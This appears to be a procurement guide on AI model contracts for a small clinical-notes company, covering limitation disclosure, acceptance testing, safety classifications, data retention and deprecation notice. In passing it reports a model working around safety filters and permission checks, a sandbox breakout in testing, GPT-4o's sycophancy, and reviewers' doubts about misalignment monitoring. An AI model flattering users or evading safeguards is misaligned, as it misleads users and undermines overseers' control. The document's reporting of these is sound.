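Requests for a guaranteed accuracy level meet stronger resistance. Bridge and colleagues expect providers to object that accuracy is probabilistic, that the parties may dispute how to measure it, and that results depend on the customer's inputs. They advise customers to accept a statistical target, specify how to measure it, and limit the promise to named tasks. National Law Review also recommends measurable commitments, but warns that an AI system's accuracy may be impossible to verify. A disclosure clause avoids most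 of this dispute because the provider reports what it has already found instead of promising a future result. It is the more realistic request for a buyer as small as NoteCo. Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

### A sample clause

NoteCo could propose this text for its order form:

> (1) "Known Limitation" means a task or condition relevant to the Intended Use in which the Provider knows that the Model makes material errors, refuses proper requests or gives answers that the Provider has deliberately restricted. (2) Before the Buyer adopts a snapshot, the Provider will disclose its Known Limitations and answer the questions in Schedule 1. Each answer will state the task, test, conditions, error rate with its unit, and date, or state that the Provider has no result. (3) The Provider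 knows what its evaluation, documentation and support teams know or would learn by a reasonable search of existing records. This clause does not require new tests. (4) The Provider will disclose a new Known Limitation, or correct an earlier answer, within ten business days of confirming the limitation or error, or within two if it could endanger health. (5) The Provider may withhold weights, source code, test questions and ways to bypass safeguards, but must describe any effect on the Intended Use. (6) The Buyer will keep the disclosures confidential, but may share them with regulators and with customers that agree to keep them confidential, and may warn anyone of a danger to health. (7) If the Provider breaches this clause in a way that materially affects the Intended Use, the Buyer may end this order without paying any unused minimum commitment.

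If the provider asks for something in return, NoteCo could accept a shorter Schedule 1 or a longer period for routine updates. It should keep the requirement that the provider answer "no result", because NoteCo learns from those answers what it has to test itself.

### Testing what the provider hasn't

An acceptance test checks whether a product works for the buyer before the buyer commits to it. Suppose 300 of NoteCo's 400 test consultations have no scanned letter and the other 100 do. Clinicians record a failure when a draft note contains a wrong dose or omits an allergy. They find no failures in the 300 consultations without a scanned letter.

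With no failures in 300 independent cases, NoteCo can put an upper 95% bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation. If the 100 consultations with letters also produced no failures, the bound for that group would be about 3%, so the evidence would be weakest for the inputs that concern NoteCo most.

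| True failure rate | Chance that 300 cases show no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A 1% rate would still mean 1,000 faulty drafts in every 100,000, before clinicians corrected them. To lower the bound to 0.1%, NoteCo would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. Its clinicians currently grade 100 a week, so this would take 30 weeks, but Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card.

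A rule that allows no failures can also reject a good model. A model that fails on one note in 1,000 has about a 25% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. If NoteCo allowed a single failure, that model would pass about 96% of the time, but the bound after one failure would rise to about 1.6%. NoteCo should choose the rule before it sees any results.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are a random sample of future work. If all 300 came from two Irish clinics, they would be weak evidence about an American emergency department. Several consultations with the same doctor aren't fully independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number from different doctors. If engineers adjusted NoteCo's instructions until these cases passed, they would need new cases for a fair test. The clinicians grading the notes can also overlook a missing allergy, and having two of them grade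 each note separately would help show how often they do. The result applies only to the snapshot, instructions and settings that NoteCo tested.

To make the test contractually binding, the order form should define a failure, identify the cases and graders, and let NoteCo leave without paying the minimum commitment if the model does not pass. Bridge and colleagues leave the schedule for test sets and methods blank for the parties to fill in, and they would settle disputes using the provider's measurement data. Using that data wouldn't suit NoteCo, because its provider can't tell whether a note is correct. A clinician whom both sides accept could review disputed notes instead.

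NoteCo still needs the provider's disclosures after a clean test, because some failures are too rare for a buyer to find. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. A fault that affected 0.01% of NoteCo's notes would have about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 cases, but a provider that monitors millions of responses could see it hundreds of times.

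## Requiring disclosure of safety classifications

Providers put extra safeguards around the models they consider most dangerous. These can include keeping customers' prompts for 30 days, passing some requests to a different model and stopping a task before it finishes. NoteCo could know how often its model misreads a dose and still not know who keeps a copy of the patient's transcript. It needs to know when the provider's safety classification of a model changes how the provider handles clinical notes, but not how well the model could help someone build a weapon.

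### The classifications and what triggers them

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can substitute for the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of that kind. The third covers systems with enough trust and access to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation.

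OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels: High, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, which could open unprecedented new ones. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with High capability before releasing it. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have safeguards during development.

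GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has classified as Critical. The company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that level for cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the classification on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model two days later. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

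The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. The levels cover areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

The EU's AI Act classifies some general-purpose models as having systemic risk. It presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of business users. It must publish a list of these models.

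| Classification | Who decides | What a buyer may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability thresholds | Anthropic | Filters on sensitive subjects; published risk analysis |
| Anthropic's "Covered Models" | Anthropic | Data retention and limits on who may use the model |
| OpenAI's High and Critical | OpenAI | Refusals, monitoring and interrupted tasks |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | Google DeepMind | Restrictions on access or use |
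| EU systemic risk | The Act's presumption, or the Commission | Little directly; the provider has extra duties |
| EU high-risk system | Mostly the product's purpose | The product's maker has extra duties |

The last row concerns NoteCo's own product, and a Critical rating for the model wouldn't make that product high-risk. If a hospital's questionnaire asks for "the AI's risk level", NoteCo should give the model's classification and the product's class as separate answers.

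### Why the levels aren't comparable

A hospital comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classified as Critical for cybersecurity, might ask whether Anthropic's model is also Critical. Anthropic has no equivalent level. None of the four thresholds in its policy is for cybersecurity, and although Anthropic considers cybersecurity when it designates a Covered Model, that designation has no levels.

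Older questionnaires may ask for a model's AI Safety Level, or ASL. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy used these levels to set the safeguards required at each degree of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company still uses ASLs to describe its current safeguards, but no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to future levels. NoteCo can therefore learn from "ASL-3" what kind of protections a model has, but not how capable it is.

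Definitions also change between versions of the same framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The May version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and the July version revised the one for automated research. Such revisions could move a model across a threshold without any change to its weights. OpenAI's framework has changed less often, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming. A classification is therefore hard to interpret without a framework version and a date.

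Providers may also have a separate framework for legal compliance. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's law and the EU's code of practice. It uses legal computing thresholds, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't, and California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The two frameworks may also define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI could accurately give two answers to a question about it, depending on which framework the customer meant.

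NoteCo can compare the practical consequences of providers' safety classifications more easily than the labels. It could ask each provider how long it keeps prompts, who can read them, which medical subjects trigger a filter, and what happens to a request that triggers one.

### How a designation overrode privacy agreements

Some companies had negotiated zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5, and designated both as Covered Models. From that day, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) required prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered either model.

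Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and a system that discards each request immediately can't connect them. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the data. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

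Anthropic's service-specific terms let the company retain and review data about the use of Covered Models, under a clause that "supersedes any modified retention commitments". These terms prevail over the main agreement, so a customer couldn't rely on an earlier promise of zero retention for these models. Forrester, a technology research firm, told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that there was no opt-out.

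Customers could keep their old terms by staying on older models. Anthropic also made it difficult to trigger retention by accident. According to its *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, requests to a Covered Model from a workspace with zero retention return an error. (A BAA is the American health-data addendum that NoteCo has signed.) If NoteCo used Anthropic's ordinary API with zero retention and an engineer switched to Fable 5, the requests would fail and Anthropic would not start storing patients' transcripts.

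NoteCo could then move to Anthropic's special API for health data, which the addendum covers and which gives access to Covered Models. But that API keeps data for the standard period, and Anthropic doesn't allow zero retention in the same API organisation. If NoteCo had promised its hospitals that no supplier would store transcripts, it would have to renegotiate those contracts before using the model.

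Large companies had the same difficulty. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use. Willing attributed part of the problem to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR allows 30-day storage only if a company has a lawful basis for it and tells the people concerned. In August, OpenAI announced a competing system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

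Anthropic responded on 1 September. On the same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest American banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for signs of serious misuse over time and send any warnings to the customer's staff. No Anthropic employee has to read the data. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

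The retention requirement is still the default, although Willing's headline suggests that Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as Covered Models on 9 November, bringing the total to six. In late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the minimum retention period and described the new safeguards as rolling out in phases from the autumn. Until the safeguards are ready, eligible customers can use the three Fable models with zero retention. Anthropic describes this arrangement as temporary and says it may change or withdraw it.

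The temporary arrangement is for customers' "own internal business applications". NoteCo sells its software to hospitals, so it might not qualify. Anthropic lets the makers of certain products extend zero retention to their business customers, but only on terms agreed with Anthropic. NoteCo should get that agreement in writing before it tells a hospital that transcripts won't be kept.

So far, Anthropic has designated models when it released them, or a day earlier. Its terms don't prevent it from designating a model that customers already use. Under its published policy, the new rules take effect when it adds the model to the list, so a company that built its product on that model could have no time to switch to another one.

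### When a safeguard intercepts a request

A safety classification can also change which model answers a request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model's safeguards could block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Forrester reports that Anthropic told users when this happened and expected it in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had set the safeguards cautiously, so they would sometimes block harmless requests.

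A consultation about a drug overdose or pesticide exposure might trigger such a filter. Fable 5 costs $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million returned, so one of NoteCo's notes would cost about ten cents. NoteCo's monthly budget of $50,000 would pay for about 500,000. If the filter caught one in every 1,000, a model that NoteCo had never tested would draft 500 notes a month. NoteCo can't use the 5% figure to estimate how many to expect, because that figure covers all users and counts sessions instead of notes.

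A person using a chat website can read a message about the switch on the screen, but NoteCo's software needs a marker it can detect automatically, so that it can warn the clinician or hold the note until someone has checked it. Forrester reports that Anthropic informs users, but later in the same article refers to "silent model downgrades". A buyer should test what its software receives when a switch happens.

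OpenAI's safeguards for Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work. If its monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitor applies only to requests in which the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a database. NoteCo's present software uses the model only to draft text, so the monitor probably wouldn't affect it. If NoteCo let the model look up a patient's medication list, the software would need a way to recover when a task stopped halfway.

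OpenAI also classifies customers' accounts, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. If NoteCo tested the model on an ordinary account but ran its product on one that OpenAI had flagged, the product could refuse requests more often than the model did in testing. NoteCo should therefore ask OpenAI how it has classified the model and whether it has applied a stricter setting to NoteCo's account.

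### How far to trust a classification

Providers mostly classify their own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends the safeguards. Both companies have a financial reason to prefer a lower classification, since safeguards are expensive and can delay a release. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. But a high classification can also help advertise a model's abilities, so a company might not always prefer the lower one.

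OpenAI published specific evidence for Astra's rating. The model scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of an operating system. A buyer could reasonably ask for this much detail about any classification. The test results came from a version with special access for security work, so they don't describe what an ordinary customer's account can do.

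Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic's reasoning more closely. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages redacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two sections of the August 2026 edition.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's conclusion that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training ruled out the danger. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

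This was a fairly light review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The remaining criticism is therefore more credible than praise would have been under the same terms.

METR had much more access for its second review, published on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As this disagreement shows, a company and a well-informed reviewer can agree that a model is safe enough to use and still differ on whether it has crossed a classification threshold.

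Both companies have since let outside assessors work inside them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto the analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

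A buyer can still learn something about what was removed from a redacted report. In its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the hidden material. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to acknowledge each redaction in the public Risk Report and aim to explain it briefly. If a reviewer wrote that a hidden passage was important to its conclusion, NoteCo could ask the provider for a confidential summary, or at least avoid telling hospitals that the public evidence is conclusive.

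NoteCo couldn't use these reports to confirm the classification of its own snapshot. The August Risk Report covers models as of 15 July, before Anthropic released Fable 5.1 or 5.2. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies, not their individual products, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. None of these reviews measures whether a model omits an allergy from a note.

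Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company stored data for 30 days far more easily than whether it placed a model in the right category. NoteCo's contract can therefore ask for a firm promise about data handling, but for the classification it should ask for an honest account of the provider's reasoning.

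### A sample clause

NoteCo could propose this text for its order form:

> (1) "Classification" means any level, category or designation that the Provider or a law gives a model because of the harm it could cause if misused or out of control. (2) Before the Buyer adopts a snapshot, the Provider will state each Classification of that snapshot, its date, the framework and version that define it, and the main evidence for it. The Provider will include any published outside review that disputes the Classification, and the Provider's response to that review. (3) The Provider will describe every safeguard that may affect the Buyer through data retention, human review, refusals, interrupted tasks or the use of another model, including any stricter setting on the Buyer's account. (4) The Provider will identify in each response, in machine-readable form, the model that produced it and any safeguard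 that blocked, stopped or redirected the request. (5) The Provider will notify the Buyer within two business days of deciding to change the Classification of a snapshot the Buyer uses. (6) A Classification does not allow the Provider to keep or review the Buyer's data beyond the limits in this order. If the Provider considers more retention necessary and the Buyer does not agree, the Provider may withdraw the snapshot from the Buyer on sixty days' notice, or sooner if necessary to prevent serious harm. (7) If a Classification changes how the Provider handles the Buyer's data, or restricts the Buyer's access, the Buyer may move its remaining commitment to another model or end this order without paying that commitment. (8) The Provider may withhold details that would help someone bypass a safeguard. (9) This clause prevails over the Provider's other terms, including any that let a designation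 override a retention commitment.

NoteCo needs 58 days to test another model and warn its hospitals, so 60 days would be just enough. Paragraph 9 has to mention designations expressly because Anthropic wrote its clause to override individual promises about retention.

Providers will object most to paragraph 6. Anthropic reports that criminals have stolen business customers' credentials and used them to misuse its models. If NoteCo's account were exempt from monitoring, someone who stole its access key could use the models unobserved. NoteCo could answer this objection by agreeing in advance to store the monitoring data itself, under a system like Anthropic's new safeguards. It probably can't get more than that, because Anthropic changed its policy only after pressure from far larger companies.

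The notice in paragraph 5 should be easier to get. OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible Critical rating the day after it reached that conclusion, so two business days is realistic. The paragraph covers only models that NoteCo already uses, so the provider wouldn't have to reveal anything about unreleased ones. The provider could still object that announcing a danger before a safeguard is ready would help attackers. NoteCo could accept a short delay in those cases, as long as the provider doesn't start keeping transcripts in the meantime.

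Paragraph 7 matters most to a buyer with a minimum commitment. Without it, a company that has promised to spend $1.2 million over two years would have to keep paying for a model its hospitals no longer allow it to use. The provider may prefer to let NoteCo spend the money on another of the provider's models. That would be acceptable if the provider still offers one that NoteCo has tested and can use under its existing privacy terms.

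## Requiring notice of model changes

NoteCo's right to move its commitment to another model is useful only if it has time to test that model before the old one changes or is withdrawn. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms guarantee that time. NoteCo can ask for it in a model-change clause, which must first define which changes are significant enough to require notice.

### Two ways to define a significant change

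A contract can list the events that require notice, such as new weights, an alias pointed to a different snapshot, a model's retirement, and changes to safety filters, routing, numerical precision or hidden instructions. The provider knows about these events in advance, so it can warn the buyer. But such a list covers many harmless changes and misses those the provider makes by accident.

The parties can also agree on a test and treat a change as significant if the results shift by more than a set amount. If NoteCo's snapshot produced a faulty note in four of its 400 test consultations in March and in 20 in June, something has probably changed. The threshold has to allow for chance differences between runs. This definition covers changes from any cause, but only if they affect the test results, and only after they reach the live service.

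Two incidents in 2025 show what each definition would have caught.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI edited the model's hidden instructions late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company hadn't announced the update because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle.

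An event list would have required OpenAI to give notice that it had trained the model further, which changed the weights, but only if the list covered all new weights. If it had covered only changes that the provider expected to be material, OpenAI could honestly have stayed silent.

A measured shift would have been a less reliable trigger for notice. OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model even though some of its expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off. NoteCo's test might have missed the problem too, because it checks for wrong doses and missing allergies. To catch a sycophantic model, NoteCo would need cases in which a clinician dictates something doubtful, such as ten times the usual dose, to check whether the draft flags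 it.

A fixed 30-day notice period would have delayed the repair until late May, just as it would have delayed the image fix in GPT-6 Sol. A clause should let a provider return to a version the buyer has already accepted, as long as it reports the change the same day.

OpenAI has since promised to tell ChatGPT users about updates to its models, "subtle" or not, and to explain each update's known limitations. The promise doesn't mention API customers, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to tell them that describing small updates is impractical.

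### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

A few months later, faults that did not involve new weights degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to bugs in the serving stack.

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing system began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too.

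On 25 August, a misconfiguration began corrupting some output, so an answer in English might contain a few Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug was in the sampling logic, which picks each token from the most likely candidates. Anthropic's chips did some of this work in 16-bit precision and some in 32-bit, so two parts of the system could rank tokens differently and the most likely token could be dropped. Anthropic had installed a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, for example by dropping the first token of "penicillin" from a clinical note.

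If a contract's list of events requiring notice had included changes to routing and precision, Anthropic might have given notice of the server change and the new code. It would have described the first as routine maintenance and the second as an improvement. Anthropic couldn't have given notice of the misrouting because it didn't know about it.

Whether a test caught the problem would have depended on when NoteCo ran it. In the first three weeks, about three of its 400 consultations would have gone to the wrong servers, and not all of those notes would have contained an error. In the worst hour, about 64 would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes.

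Customers waited 43 days after the first bug appeared for a full explanation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public record of the incident, reported on 12 September that the company had found the root causes and linked to a detailed account on 17 September. NoteCo would have needed the affected models and dates much sooner, so that clinicians could recheck the notes from those days.

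InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which Anthropic made three changes to its programming tool without altering the model's weights or the API. On 4 March 2026, it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort because the screen seemed to freeze while the model worked. On 16 April, it added a hidden instruction to make answers shorter. Anthropic found that this instruction, combined with other prompt changes, had made the tool write worse code, and removed it on 20 April.

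| Change | Would an event list catch it? | Would a test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, as new weights | Only if the test covered sycophancy |
| Misrouted requests, August 2025 | No, because it was an accident | Probably not at 0.8%; more likely at 16% |
| Foreign characters, August 2025 | Perhaps, as a configuration change | Only if an affected request was in the sample |
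| Lost tokens, August 2025 | Yes, as new token-selection code | Uncertain, because the fault came and went |
| Shorter answers in Claude Code, April 2026 | Yes, as a hidden instruction | Uncertain; Anthropic's tests missed the tool's problems at first |

### Combining the definitions

NoteCo should use both definitions and attach different duties to each. The provider should have to give full notice of new weights, a re-pointed alias or a retirement, whatever effect it expects the change to have.

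Providers adjust filters, routing, precision, hidden instructions and default settings much more often. NoteCo could accept shorter notice of these changes and require it only when the provider expects a change to alter answers for NoteCo's use or has test results showing that it will. Anthropic's instruction to shorten answers would meet that condition because it was meant to change them, but the server change of 29 August would not.

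The list should also cover the settings a request may contain. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets "temperature", which controls how random the answers are. If NoteCo's engineers moved to that version without removing the setting, every request would fail.

The agreed test covers changes that the list misses. A bad result can oblige the provider to disclose what it has changed and to reverse any change that caused the result. It can't give NoteCo advance notice, because NoteCo runs the test itself.

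### How much notice providers give before retiring a model

A snapshot protects NoteCo from new weights only until the provider retires it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants and image generators. Notice for previews may be as short as two weeks. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire models sooner if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Both companies post the retirement date online and email customers who are using the model. These policies apply to direct customers, and some cloud platforms set their own dates.

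| Model | Notice | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 |
| OpenAI tts-1 (speech) | 1 October 2026 | 6 January 2027 | 97 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| Claude 2, 2.1 and Sonnet 3 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 181 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 |
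| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 |

Since December 2025, Anthropic has given 60 to 62 days' notice every time, so buyers should plan for only the stated minimum.

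#### Why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 appear to be generally available models, so OpenAI's policy would normally give them six months' notice. Digital Matters, a small trade site, noted the discrepancy within a week in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) and found no explanation in OpenAI's announcement. The dates were unchanged on 4 December, according to the site's *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

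OpenAI may have relied on its exception for safety or compliance, but it hasn't said so. It could also regard these older models as outside the six-month class, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are not chat, coding or research versions, which are its examples of specialised variants. Two weeks earlier it had given GPT-5.1 the full six months' notice, so it hadn't abandoned the policy altogether. The shorter notice remains unexplained, so it would be premature to call it a breach. A customer could argue that OpenAI's documentation warranty covers the stated notice period, but OpenAI could reply that the warranty concerns how the service works, or invoke the safety or compliance exception.

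The shutdown is harder on customers who have fine-tuned one of these models, or trained it further on their own examples. Their versions stop working the same day, and OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to new jobs on 6 January. Digital Matters concludes that these customers have no OpenAI model left to retrain on. The recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token, but by default it reasons before answering, which can raise the total cost, slow answers and break older software.

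#### Policies that change

In the edition of *Model Deprecations* from about autumn 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year away. For the first snapshot of Claude Sonnet 3.5, that date was June 2025. Anthropic retired the model in October 2025, after the guaranteed date but with only 76 days' notice. It may have changed its policy before it announced the retirement, in which case it broke no promise then in force, but a buyer who had planned on six months' notice would still have had less time than expected.

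OpenAI's minimum notice periods are recent. An edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* from about the end of 2025 stated no minimums and recorded that the company had once given users of its Codex models three days' notice, in March 2023. The summer 2026 edition had the minimums and a promise to give "as much notice as reasonably possible" in urgent cases. OpenAI has since removed that promise and added image generators to the three-month class. On 10 November it gave 92 days' notice to users of gpt-image-2.

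Changes to a model's shutdown date sometimes favour customers. OpenAI first said that codex-mini-latest would stop on 16 January 2026, then moved the date to 12 February. But a company can't count on an extension, so NoteCo should copy the notice period into its order form.

### Why NoteCo needs 90 days

NoteCo's usual 58 days cover only testing and notice to its existing hospitals. Suppose it wins a contract with a large hospital group that has its own clinical safety committee. NoteCo hires more clinicians to grade notes, which cuts testing from 28 days to 20. The committee then takes 30 days to approve the results. The group's contract then requires 25 days' notice to its clinics, and NoteCo needs 15 days to move them to the new model in stages.

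| Step | Days | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 20 | Day 20 |
| Clinical approval | 30 | Day 50 |
| Notice to clinics | 25 | Day 75 |
| Rollout | 15 | Day 90 |

If the provider gives 60 days' notice, the old model stops ten days into NoteCo's notice to the clinics, leaving NoteCo 30 days short. If NoteCo gave that notice during the committee's review, the total would fall to 65 days, which is still too long, and NoteCo would be announcing a model that the committee might reject.

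OpenAI's 92 days' notice to GPT-4.1 users would have been two days longer than the process required, if nobody took time off at Christmas. A Claude Opus 4.5 customer that started the same process on 23 November would finish on 21 February, a month after the model's retirement.

NoteCo can gain time by starting to replace a model before it receives notice of the model's retirement. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2 the date is 9 November 2027, so NoteCo could start replacing that model on 11 August 2027 and be ready in time however much notice it got. NoteCo would sometimes replace a model sooner than necessary, and it would be relying on a date that Anthropic publishes under the heading "tentative". Asking Anthropic to make the date binding is a modest request, since the company already expects to keep to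 it. OpenAI lists dates only for models whose retirement it has announced.

Starting early also requires that a replacement model be available to test. The recommended replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic seems to have released only two days before it announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement. NoteCo could have tested the older Sonnet 5 instead, but it would have had to replace that model sooner.

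### Why providers retire models

Anthropic's main reason is capacity. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to the number served. If each model stays available for about 14 months, keeping every one for another 30 days would increase the number in service by about 7%. That is a substantial burden for a company short of computing power, and a single customer spending $600,000 a year can't justify it.

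OpenAI has also cited low usage. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports the company's figure that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and adds that every extra model requires more customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring. The 0.1% figure is for ChatGPT, where a person can switch models in a few seconds. It is weaker evidence about the API, where a customer such as NoteCo may depend on a little-used model in every hospital it serves.

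Providers can choose to retire a model in stages. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but let business and education customers keep using it in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, 49 days longer. OpenAI may also sell some API developers dedicated capacity, which lets them keep using a model after its shutdown date. NoteCo should ask the price of this capacity before it signs, although a buyer of its size may not get an offer.

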